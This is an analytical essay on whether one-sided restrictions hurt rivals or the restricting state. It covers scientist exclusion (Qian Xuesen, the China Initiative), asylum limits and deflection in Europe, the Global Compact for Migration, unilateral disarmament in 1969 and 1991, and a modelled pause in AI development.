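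Popular accounts fill this gap with a remark that Qian was worth five divisions wherever he went. The South China Morning Post's *Missile pioneer left his mark on both sides of the Pacific* attributes it to Kimball, but only as something he "reportedly said". Even if he did say it, he was guessing, because Qian had not yet done anything for China. A 1998 U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency briefing claimed that Qian had worked on the Titan missile in the 1950s and taken its technology to China. But Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, points out that the government did not award the first Titan contract until October 1955, after Qian had left.

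Qian's case clearly supports the premise that a rival gains, because the United States lost one of its best rocket scientists to China. It cannot show how much a rival gains on average. People remember Qian because he was exceptional, and few of the other scholars the government held can have mattered nearly as much to China. A government that treated every suspected scientist as another Qian would greatly overestimate what it stood to lose by letting them go or driving them out.

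His release also shows that a state can use a limit as a bargaining chip. Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations and had recently fought each other in Korea, yet they carried out an exchange that both could verify immediately.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and counter other threats from China. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

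Most of the academics faced accusations about paperwork rather than spying. American funding agencies require applicants to declare other jobs and grants, so that the agencies can spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. A professor who left a Chinese university off the form might have been hiding something important or might have thought a summer visit did not count.

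Prosecutors often failed to prove the more serious accusations. The FBI arrested Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2019 on suspicion of hiding a job in China. In July 2024 an appeals court threw out the last of the ten charges against him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest in January 2021, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

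The department formally ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, as *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes. The next day Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the Initiative had produced very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. That is a fair judgment of the university cases, but the cases against company employees were stronger.

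### Who left and who stayed

In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Xie and colleagues tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

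Departures were already rising before the Initiative, as China offered scientists more money and prestige, so this increase can't all be attributed to the Initiative. From 2010 to 2021, departures rose by about 10 percent a year on average. Steady growth at that rate would have produced nearly the same total as the study found (19,955), and would have raised departures by about a third between 2018 and 2021 without any Initiative. The paper's charts show returns to China growing steadily before 2018 and then speeding up in most fields. The Initiative probably pushed some people out, but many of those who left after 2018 would have left anyway.

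The paper also reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, taken between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared that a mistake on a form could get them into legal trouble.

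These figures probably overstate the fear. The survey did not use a random sample, and the researchers ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. They warn that its likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's harm. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, and the researchers describe the number who have returned to China as very small relative to the whole group. But a scientist who stays and stops applying for grants may do less research, and counts of departures do not include that loss.

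There is direct evidence of that loss in medical research. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder in the field, investigated grant holders' links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* finds that scientists who had worked with Chinese partners published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost NIH funding for several years.

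Weaker evidence comes from *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), which examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Nearly half had been faculty members for seven years or less, which the paper interprets as a sign that tensions had damaged the group, especially its older members. But the paper also reports that the group grew by about 10 percent a year. A group growing that fast doubles in a little over seven years, so about half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

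### What returning scientists produced

A Chinese university may gain less from a returning scientist than an American one loses. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) summarises a study of papers in the most selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The number of scientists moving back to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States. Chemists who returned went on to outperform similar colleagues who stayed in America, but life scientists fell behind theirs. Physicists who returned did better than similar Chinese colleagues who stayed but worse than non-Chinese ones.

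When Chinese scientists first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their own work, measured by citations, also rose, by about 8 percent that year and about 15 percent three years later. The quota study found the reverse in the United States, where most of the loss fell on colleagues. The new study also links each additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17 percent improvement among local scientists who had never worked with one. That figure is weaker evidence that returnees caused the improvement, because universities that are already improving attract people from abroad more easily.

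The United States still gets some benefit from scientists who leave, because Americans can use the research they publish abroad. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, followed people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities from 1980 onwards. About 10 percent left the country within five years and 25 percent within 15. American patent holders made about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work these scientists published before leaving, and 50 percent of citations to work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent.

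The loss is therefore partial, at least for open research. Patent citations reveal little about weapons work, because a scientist who joins a Chinese missile institute will publish very little that an American company can use. The figures also cover every nationality and destination.

More recent departures are harder to explain. A November 2026 column by Hu Xijin on Phoenix (凤凰网) cites a preliminary count by researchers at Princeton and Harvard, who found that 668 scientists of Chinese descent gave up tenured or tenure-track posts in the United States between 2022 and 2026. Some went to countries other than China. Hu, a nationalist commentator, presents them as deserting America, but his main example, the Harvard statistician Jun Liu, wanted to be near his mother and to build a new department. Liu accepted a post at Tsinghua University in Beijing shortly before Donald Trump's election victory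 in 2024, for pay no better than in America. He does blame anti-Chinese feeling in the United States for making it so hard to work with his old colleagues.

Cuts to federal research funding are also pushing scientists overseas, as Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports, and foreign universities are recruiting them with promises of stable money. This newer pressure affects American researchers of all backgrounds, so a count of departures of Chinese scientists since 2025 reflects both suspicion and the cuts.

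The China Initiative fits the strategic argument better than the quotas do, because it was meant to protect American security against China. If it drove capable scientists to Chinese laboratories and made others avoid federal research, it worked against that purpose. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how much theft it prevented.

### The case for keeping some people out

Insiders do steal secrets for China. In 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of stealing formulas for the coatings inside drink cans from American employers to start a business with a Chinese partner. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. Kao and Tadepalli found that such thefts can do a company severe and lasting damage.

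China's government also recruits openly. Its Thousand Talents Program, begun in 2008, offered scientists abroad money and laboratories to work in China, sometimes part-time while they kept their foreign jobs. Such recruitment is not espionage in itself, and other countries do it too, but a professor with a secret second contract may pass on unpublished results or start a Chinese copy of a laboratory that American taxpayers funded.

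But these cases do not support a rule based on nationality or ancestry. A bar on Chinese nationals would not have covered You, who had become an American citizen. The best-known academic convicted under the China Initiative was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist of no Chinese descent, who had lied to investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Program. In 2025 he took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

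Hannas, Chang and Chou argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that China can benefit from Chinese scientists while they work abroad. The scientists' return may therefore harm the United States less than people assume, and may not be in China's interest. If so, keeping a scientist in America does not keep all her knowledge there. The argument is stronger for scientists with closer working ties to Chinese institutions.

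### Comparing the secrets with the lost work

A government deciding whether to exclude a scientist has to compare what she might take away with the work it will lose. Let w be the value of her future work to the United States, p the chance that she would pass secrets to a rival, and k the damage if she did. If the government excludes her, let q be the chance that she works for the rival instead, and v the value of her work there. A government that cares about the gap between the two countries should exclude her only if

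p × k > w + q × v.

Suppose w and v are both 1, and she has an even chance of working for the rival if excluded. The right-hand side is then 1.5. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that she would pass on secrets, those secrets must be worth more than 150 times her future work to justify keeping her out. The design of a warhead might be worth that much, but hardly anything in a university laboratory that publishes its results is. Controlling access to particular projects therefore makes more sense than barring people from the country.

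The comparison changes for a scientist who has worked in the country for years, because she takes what she has learned with her. If h is the value of that knowledge to the rival, the country loses w + q × (v + h) by driving her out. Qian's h was large by 1950 because the American military had given him access to its rocket research for years. A government that fears a leak loses least by excluding a scientist before she arrives, but it also has the least information about her then.

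Screening also keeps out harmless scientists, because when thieves are rare, even a good check refuses mostly innocent people. Imagine 100,000 applicants, of whom 100 would steal secrets, and a check that catches 80 of the thieves but wrongly refuses 5 percent of everyone else. It would turn away about 5,000 harmless people, more than 60 for every thief it caught. A pool of this size is realistic, since *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Real checks may be more or less accurate than this one.

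### Bars on Chinese students and researchers

Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed on 29 May 2020, screens Chinese graduate students and researchers by institution. It bars those who have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research to strengthen the armed forces. It does not apply to undergraduates. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it, and the Biden administration kept it in force.

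A rule against applicants from universities with military ties is easier to defend than a rule against a whole nationality. Several Chinese universities work closely with the military, and their graduates are more likely than others to take what they learn back to it. But the government has not published a list of the organisations it means, and an applicant can fall under the rule because of where she took her first degree, even if she never did any military work. Refusing these applicants may also help the military, because a student turned away for attending one of these universities may well go back there for her doctorate.

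In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with connections to the Communist Party or in critical fields. The party has about 100 million members, so a connection to it is very weak evidence that a student will steal anything. That August President Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, well above the 2019 peak, which left students planning a five-year doctorate unable to rely on either statement.

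Seth (2026) reported in *'China Initiative 2.0'* that by June 2026 immigration lawyers and activists were saying the administration had stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists. Because these lawyers and activists deal mostly with people in trouble, they can notice a new wave of cases more easily than they can judge how common such cases are. Any effect on departures will take years to show up in publication records.

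China recruited harder instead of copying these limits, offering research grants and the new K visa, but it has had little success so far among foreigners in AI. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The United States therefore has far more to lose than China if each side starts excluding the other's scientists.

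Despite these limits, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024 for another five years. They narrowed it to basic research, leaving out the critical and emerging technologies that worry American officials most, and added protections for researchers' safety.

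## Asylum limits and the Global Compact for Migration

Refusing an engineer usually hurts the country that does it, but refusing asylum seekers, who ask for protection from persecution at home, often shifts a burden to neighbouring countries, which are usually allies. The receiving state has to house them while officials examine their claims, and voters often object. Researchers call it deflection when stricter rules in one country lead people to apply in a neighbouring one. The fear is that the neighbours will then tighten their own rules.

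On 4 January 2016, Sweden, which had received about 163,000 asylum applications the year before, began requiring identity papers from everyone arriving from Denmark by train, bus or ferry. Within hours, Denmark started checks on its border with Germany, because its government expected people who could no longer reach Sweden to stay in Denmark.

### How many people tighter rules deflect

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each receive 1,000 applications a year. A country that tightens its rules loses 290 applicants, of whom 200 apply in the other country and 90 apply in neither. The table gives applications in A first, then in B.

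| | B keeps its rules | B tightens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 710 |
| A tightens | 710 / 1,200 | 910 / 910 |

Each government gets fewer applications by tightening, whatever the other does, so both tighten and end up with 910 each. If they care only about the number of applications, neither will regret tightening, and the people who needed protection bear the loss. But if all 290 had applied next door, both countries would be back at 1,000 applications, with harsher rules. Whether tightening by both countries reduces applications therefore depends on how many people give up rather than apply elsewhere.

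The figure of 290 matches an estimate from a study of "safe country" lists. A government that puts a country on its list presumes that the country's citizens don't need protection and applies stricter criteria to them. For *The externalities of immigration policies on migration flows*, Guichard and Machado (2025) collected monthly data on asylum applications from 199 countries of origin to 19 rich destinations between 2000 and 2017. They found that listing a country cut its citizens' applications to the destination that listed it by 29 percent.

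They then used a model of how people choose between destinations to simulate the effects on other countries. In the simulation, people from the listed country moved to other destinations, while people from unlisted countries moved towards the country with the list, which regained some of the applicants it had lost. The effect on neighbours was larger where more people were moving.

The 29 percent figure is based on observed applications. The deflection estimate is less certain because it comes from the simulation. Governments also tend to list countries whose citizens rarely win asylum, and an applicant with a weak claim may respond to a list very differently from a Syrian fleeing a war.

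*Reduction or deflection?*, an earlier study of European asylum policy by the Norwegian researchers Brekke, Røed and Schøne, found that stricter rules reduced arrivals in the country that adopted them and deflected some people to other countries. When groups of destination countries tightened their rules, the total number of people who left to seek asylum also fell. Joint tightening therefore seems to give governments some of what they want. But a fall in applications does not show that fewer people are in danger, since some of those who no longer applied in Europe may have stayed in a war zone or a camp.

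Germany did the opposite in August 2015, when it stopped applying the Dublin Regulation to Syrians. Under that regulation, the first EU country an asylum seeker enters is often responsible for the claim. In the conference paper *Targeting the Pull Factor*, Suzuki compared Germany with a weighted mix of other European countries and estimated that the change brought 16,833 more Syrian applications a month. This estimate doesn't show how many Syrians would otherwise have stayed out of Europe. If some would have applied in Hungary or Sweden, the comparison countries lost applicants to Germany, which inflates the estimate. Suzuki therefore also modeled the effects across 27 countries. Application dates are also an imprecise measure of when people arrived, because German offices were so overloaded that many who came in 2015 could not apply until 2016.

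Some people who are refused asylum stay without legal status instead of going home or to a neighbouring country. In *Do restrictive asylum and visa policies increase irregular migration into Europe?*, Czaika and Hobolth examined 29 European states in the 2000s and estimated that a 10 percent rise in asylum rejections increased the number of irregular migrants by 2 to 4 percent. A 10 percent rise in refusals of short-stay visas increased irregular border entries by 4 to 7 percent. Nobody can precisely count people who avoid the authorities, and the totals depend partly on how hard the police look for them. If the estimates are roughly right, rejecting more claims reduces migration by less than a government's asylum statistics suggest.

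Deals with countries on the way to Europe also divert people. The Irish Times' *A decade on from crisis, Europe claims control of migration* (2026) reports that departures from Tunisia fell after it signed an agreement with the EU in 2023, but those from Libya and Algeria rose. It also reports that arrivals through western Africa fell by 60 percent in the first 11 months of 2025, after a €210 million deal with Mauritania.

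The studies agree that deflection is real but accounts for only part of the effect. They do not give a reliable figure for the share of people who go to a neighbouring country, and that share probably varies a great deal with nationality and route.

### Belarus in 2021 and Russia from 2023

Asylum law limits a state's freedom to refuse people. The Refugee Convention bans returning people to persecution, and the European Convention on Human Rights similarly bans returning them to torture. These bans generally oblige a government to hear a person's claim before removing them. A rival state can exploit that duty by sending people to the border.

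In 2021, after the EU had imposed sanctions on President Alexander Lukashenko's government, Belarus encouraged, helped and in some cases forced tens of thousands of people, mainly from Asia and Africa, to cross into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026). The three states often responded with "pushbacks", returning people to Belarus without examining their asylum claims. Some of those people died of cold in the forests between the two sets of border guards.

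European governments call the practice "instrumentalisation". On paper, Belarus and Russia have the same duty to refugees as Poland, because both have joined the Refugee Convention. But Belarus has never belonged to the European human rights system and Russia has left it, so no international court can hold them to that duty in the way the Strasbourg court can hold Poland.

The first effective response came in November 2021 and involved no change to asylum law. Under EU pressure, Turkey stopped selling Iraqis, Syrians and Yemenis plane tickets to Minsk, and Iraq flew several thousand of its citizens home. Attempts to cross the border fell sharply that winter, partly because of the cold. They later rose again, partly because people began travelling through Russia.

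In the autumn of 2023 about 1,300 asylum seekers reached Finland through its land crossings with Russia, which had previously turned back travellers without visas for the EU. Finland accused Russia of helping them, which Russia denied, and has kept all of these crossings closed since 15 December 2023, according to Xinhua's *Finland to extend border security law, keep land crossings with Russia closed* (2026). The asylum seekers were a tiny fraction of the number who arrived in Sweden in 2015, but Finnish ministers were more worried that Russia could increase the number whenever it chose.

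### New rules in Poland and Finland

Finland's Border Security Act of July 2024 lets the government restrict asylum applications in parts of the border area if other measures cannot protect national security. Parliament had to pass it as an exception to the constitution. Parliament extended the law in 2025 and again on 18 November 2026, when it voted 170 to 19 to keep the law in force until the end of 2028 (Teige, 2026, *Parliament Extends Finland's Asylum Turnback Law*). Someone facing removal could ask border guards to reconsider, but the request would not delay the return. President Alexander Stubb confirmed the latest extension on 27 November (Teige, 2026, *Finland Extends Its Border Law*).

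No Finnish government has used the power. The interior ministry says that closing the crossings was enough to stop the arrivals and that people did not start crossing elsewhere. The law might still deter Russia from trying, but nobody can observe that, and the closures alone would explain why the arrivals stopped. The closures also prevent people who live in Finland from driving to see relatives in Russia.

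Poland went further and suspended the right to claim asylum at its border with Belarus on 27 March 2025. The suspension lasts 60 days, but the government can extend it with the consent of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Nasz Dziennik's *Czasowe zawieszenie prawa do azylu na granicy z Białorusią przedłużone* (2026) indicates that the government had extended it eight times before another extension began on 18 September 2026, almost 18 months after the suspension started.

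Maciej Duszczyk, Poland's deputy interior minister for migration, said that pregnant women, children and people facing persecution in Belarus could still apply for asylum. *Poland halted asylum claims at the Belarus border* (Ciobanu, 2026) reports that Poland's ombudsman and aid groups disputed this. Karolina Czerwinska, of a Polish legal aid group for migrants, said visibly pregnant women might stand a chance but guards typically doubted teenagers and the sick. When guards apply these exceptions at the fence with no lawyer present, it is hard for anyone else to check their decisions.

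### What the courts have allowed

Europe's two main courts have differed on how far governments may restrict asylum. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that Lithuania could not use illegal entry as a reason to stop people applying for asylum, even during an emergency it had declared over mass arrivals. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, gave governments more discretion on 24 November 2026.

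The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided three cases about 2021 and 2022 removals to Belarus, brought by Afghans against Poland, Iraqi Kurds against Latvia and Cubans against Lithuania. *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), the court's press release, explains the new test. States may close their borders entirely. They must normally check that another country has an adequate asylum procedure before sending an asylum seeker there without examining the claim, but they no longer need to if that country is itself directing migrants at them.

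They still have to identify people who are evidently vulnerable because of age, illness or disability, and people with a specific basis for claiming that removal would expose them to a real and immediate risk of death or serious ill-treatment. The second group has to provide what evidence it reasonably can.

The European Court of Human Rights found that Latvia had violated the ban on inhuman treatment by removing children and the relatives with them, but not by removing the other adults. It ruled by eleven votes to six that Lithuania's removals did not violate the ban. The one Afghan who won on this point against Poland did so because Poland removed him while the court's interim order in his case was in force. The three states must pay €182,500 in total, including sums for other complaints, according to Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over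 pushbacks* (2026).

Poland's government hailed the judgments as a victory, while Amnesty International, in *Europe* (2026), called them "a devastating blow to the absolute prohibition of torture". That description of the rule is too strong, because the court still forbids removing anyone who faces a real risk of torture, but the criticism has more force in practice. A man beaten by Belarusian guards may have no document to prove it, and a border guard has good reason to decide quickly. The Afghan who won his case had reached a court in France before his removal, which few people in a border forest can do.

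The test also gives governments that want fewer asylum seekers a reason to accuse a neighbour of hostile intent. A state counts as instrumentalising migration if, with a hostile purpose, it encourages, facilitates or forces people to cross the border, and "facilitates" could cover a guard who deliberately ignores them. Later cases may be less obvious than the flagrant Belarusian operation.

The Strasbourg cases did not concern Poland's 2025 suspension, and EU law is stricter. This helps explain why Poland has asked the EU to change its rules.

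### The EU's Pact and the choice it offers

EU states agreed on the Pact on Migration and Asylum in 2024 and have applied it since 12 June 2026. It requires screening at the EU's outer borders and sets deadlines for deciding some claims there. To address deflection, a permanent solidarity mechanism requires each state to either take in asylum seekers from states under pressure or contribute money or operational support, as CESRAN's *The Reshaping of the European and UK Migration System* describes.

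The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum bases each member state's share on its population and the size of its economy, and one relocation counts as €20,000. A country with a share of 1,000 relocations could accept 1,000 people, pay €20 million, or accept 400 people and pay €12 million. It could also send staff or equipment of the same value if the receiving state agreed. For the first year, governments set a total of 21,000 relocations or €420 million.

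They included this choice because compulsion had failed. In 2015 the EU decided to move up to 160,000 people out of Italy and Greece, but other states took only about 35,000. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic refused to comply, and the Court of Justice did not rule against them until 2020, long after the scheme had ended. Everyone knew about the breach at once, but enforcement took years, which suggests that easy verification is not enough to make states keep a promise about asylum.

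The price of €20,000 is probably too low to lead to much relocation. Housing, schooling and supporting a refugee can cost more than that within a couple of years, so a government that sees refugees only as a cost will pay rather than take them in. The money helps Italy or Greece, but the people stay there. States already under strain can also ask to contribute less, and the European Commission found Poland eligible for a reduction in the first round.

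The Pact shows that neighbours can accept binding terms when one country's rules affect another's arrivals, though those terms include faster refusals as well as shared responsibility. Ciobanu reported that the Pact already lets a state in a border crisis take longer to process claims and detain people for longer, but Duszczyk still called it "not enough". On 16 September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised an "emergency response framework" for "engineered and weaponized" migration, but did not say which procedures it would relax.

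Her announcement followed a crisis that July, when more than 70,000 people suddenly crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave in North Africa. Duszczyk said the crisis had made the EU realise that what happened to Poland could happen to others. Tineke Strik, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, feared that the framework would extend the Polish model to the whole EU. The Commission planned to present the framework by the end of the year, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB Komisyonu, göç konusunda yeni acil müdahale çerçevesini yıl sonuna kadar sunmayı planlıyor*.

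In the same October speech, von der Leyen said that irregular crossings into the EU had fallen by 56 percent in two years and asylum applications by 19 percent. Most of the fall in crossings cannot be due to the Pact, because it happened before the Pact applied. The fall also makes it harder to justify suspending asylum on the basis of numbers, and supporters rely more on what Belarus or Russia might do next.

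### The Global Compact for Migration

No comparable deal exists worldwide. The closest is the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, which governments adopted in December 2018. It has 23 objectives on subjects such as data, smuggling, labour recruitment and the return of migrants. A separate compact covers refugees.

The Compact creates no legal obligations, and no court or inspector enforces it. States report on themselves voluntarily and meet every four years to review progress. The Compact also affirms national control of migration. A later UN General Assembly resolution lists national sovereignty among its guiding principles, alongside human rights and international cooperation.

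The United States left the negotiations on the Compact in December 2017, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *United States fails to participate in key global conversations on migration*. When the General Assembly endorsed the Compact a year later, 152 states voted for it, 12 abstained and five voted against: the United States, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Israel. Global Observatory's *Governing Migration beyond Washington* (2026) describes how some governments then changed sides. Brazil rejected the Compact under Jair Bolsonaro and returned to it under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Biden administration endorsed its vision in 2021, and the second Trump administration rejected it again.

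The second review of the Compact took place in New York in May 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that states had opened more legal routes, improved search and rescue, and supported safer returns. His report for the meeting counted at least 200,000 victims of trafficking in four years and more than 15,000 people who died or disappeared on migration routes in two years, according to UN Geneva's *Countries make progress on migration pact, but more work remains* (2026). These gains and harms are weak evidence of the Compact's own effect. Some states would have opened legal routes anyway because they needed workers, and deaths in the Sahara can hardly be blamed on a voluntary agreement.

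The United States did not attend, and three days after the meeting it issued a statement rejecting the declaration the others had agreed. On 20 May the General Assembly endorsed the declaration by 147 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' summary of the day's business, *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. Italy and Slovakia now voted against it, along with the Czech Republic, Israel, Poland and the United States, but Hungary did not. Support had slipped since 2018, mostly because more states abstained.

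### Why host states avoid binding promises

When states refuse binding rules on migration, their objections rarely mention fear of cheating by rivals, which suggests that this fear is not their main reason. The American delegate said in May that "the era of mass migration is over" and spoke of security, public money and social cohesion. Italy, speaking also for Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, complained that the declaration did not distinguish clearly enough between regular and irregular migration. Governments do not always give their real reasons, but these had little motive to hide a worry about Russia or China.

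Belarus, China and Russia all supported the Compact in 2018, and its main opponents were host states that did not want to be told whom to admit. Belarus's vote did not help Poland in 2021, which is a fair argument against relying on declarations. But that argument does not explain why the United States objected to a non-binding text.

In 1990 the UN General Assembly adopted a binding convention on the rights of migrant workers and their families. About 60 states have joined it, many of them countries that send workers abroad, but the United States and the members of the EU have not. Verification problems and rivalry are unlikely to explain why, because they could easily check whether other rich countries were keeping the convention's rules, and most of those countries are their allies.

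Host states gain little from such a promise. If Germany promises to admit more Nigerians, the benefit goes mainly to them and their families, and a matching French promise does little for Germany. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told delegates that states had adopted the Compact "in every state's own self-interest", according to a United Nations transcript. She was right that no government can manage migration alone. A country cannot deport people, for example, unless their home country takes them back. But a host state can get that help in a separate deal, without promising anything to the rest of the world. IGCC's *How Identitarian Rhetoric Is Reshaping U.S. Migration Diplomacy* notes that even the Trump administration still cooperates with other governments on migration case by case.

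Rivals matter more to the binding rules that states have already accepted. Poland and Finland would have had a much weaker case for restricting asylum at their borders without the actions of Belarus and Russia. But those rules are also under pressure for other reasons. No hostile neighbour is sending migrants to the Netherlands, yet the parties in its governing coalition want to lead an effort to modernise the refugee treaties, according to Clingendael (2026), a research institute in The Hague. In May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 members of the Council of Europe, the body behind the human rights convention, affirmed their "undeniable sovereign right" to control the entry of foreigners. Their declaration mentioned instrumentalisation, but it also signalled openness to processing asylum claims in other countries, which would mostly affect people whom no rival had sent.

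Governments do make and enforce deals when both sides want something. In 2021 the EU made visas harder for Gambians to get because Gambia was not taking back citizens whom EU states wanted to deport. The EU later raised the visa fee, then withdrew the increase in 2024 after Gambia began to cooperate more.

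## One-sided restraint in weapons and AI

States have sometimes disarmed before their rivals with good results, though critics call one-sided limits "unilateral disarmament". The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, both times before Moscow had promised anything. The Soviet Union later signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it. In 1991 it announced similar nuclear cuts within days and later made most of them.

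### Biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would limit its research to defences such as vaccines, and would dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military had destroyed the stocks by 1973.

Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted when he renounced biological weapons. Germs act slowly, and the wind can blow them back over the army that released them. The United States could also answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons were dangerous to America mainly because they were cheap, so a superpower had no interest in showing poorer countries how to build them.

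Britain had already proposed an international ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

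The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and it greatly expanded the programme just after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme better.

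In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found this plausible. His team could not visit the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it showed that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The West therefore had no witness from inside the programme until 14 years after the treaty took effect. In the earlier payoff example, even a fairly patient government would cheat if discovery took more than ten years.

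Faster discovery might not have stopped the Soviet programme either. The United States had given up biological weapons because it had little use for them, so it could not credibly threaten to start making them again. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

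Nixon's decision nevertheless did little harm to the United States. The Soviet programme began before the decision and would probably have continued without it, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines and take its long-range bombers off constant alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts conditional on its answer. Eight days later President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

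Bush was in a hurry because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and thousands of Soviet warheads were in republics that might soon be independent. The treaty the two countries had just negotiated on long-range weapons had taken nine years. American nuclear shells in Germany had also lost their purpose when the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe dissolved in July.

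By May 1992 all the Soviet short-range warheads in other republics had gone to Russia. In July Bush reported that the American withdrawal was complete. Neither side inspected the other. Governments such as Ukraine's knew when the weapons left their territory, but nobody outside Russia could count the warheads it destroyed afterwards.

The pledges had no legal force, and Russia has not kept all of them. In 2018 the American government accused it of violating them, and in 2023 Russia said it had moved some nuclear weapons to Belarus. Even so, its stock of short-range warheads fell from perhaps 20,000 in 1991 to between 1,000 and 2,000, by American estimates. Some of the warheads it scrapped were old, and it would have scrapped them without the pledges.

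| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Main American motive | The weapons were of little use and easy for others to copy | Soviet warheads might fall into the wrong hands |
| What outsiders could see | Very little, because weapons work looked like medical research | The withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads |
| Inspections | None | None |
| Cost to the United States | Low, because it kept nuclear weapons | Low, because it kept long-range weapons and some bombs |
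| Soviet response | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | Announced similar cuts and made most of them |

The outcomes differed partly because of visibility, but probably more because of Soviet motives. In 1991 Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring warheads back from restive republics, and Bush's announcement let him do it without appearing to give in. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders still wanted biological weapons. Inspections cannot explain the difference, since neither case had any.

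Both cases also involved weapons that the United States could easily do without. Governments rarely give up their most valuable weapons first, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a government did.

### How long the leader in AI can pause

No state has yet stopped developing advanced AI to see whether a rival would follow, so the evidence comes from models and games. *Agreements Have a Clock*, published by the economist Li Gan in November 2026, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader at full speed needs 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the supply of computing power doubles every six months.

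The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Safety research reduces this risk, and moving quickly to more capable systems increases it. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 percent.

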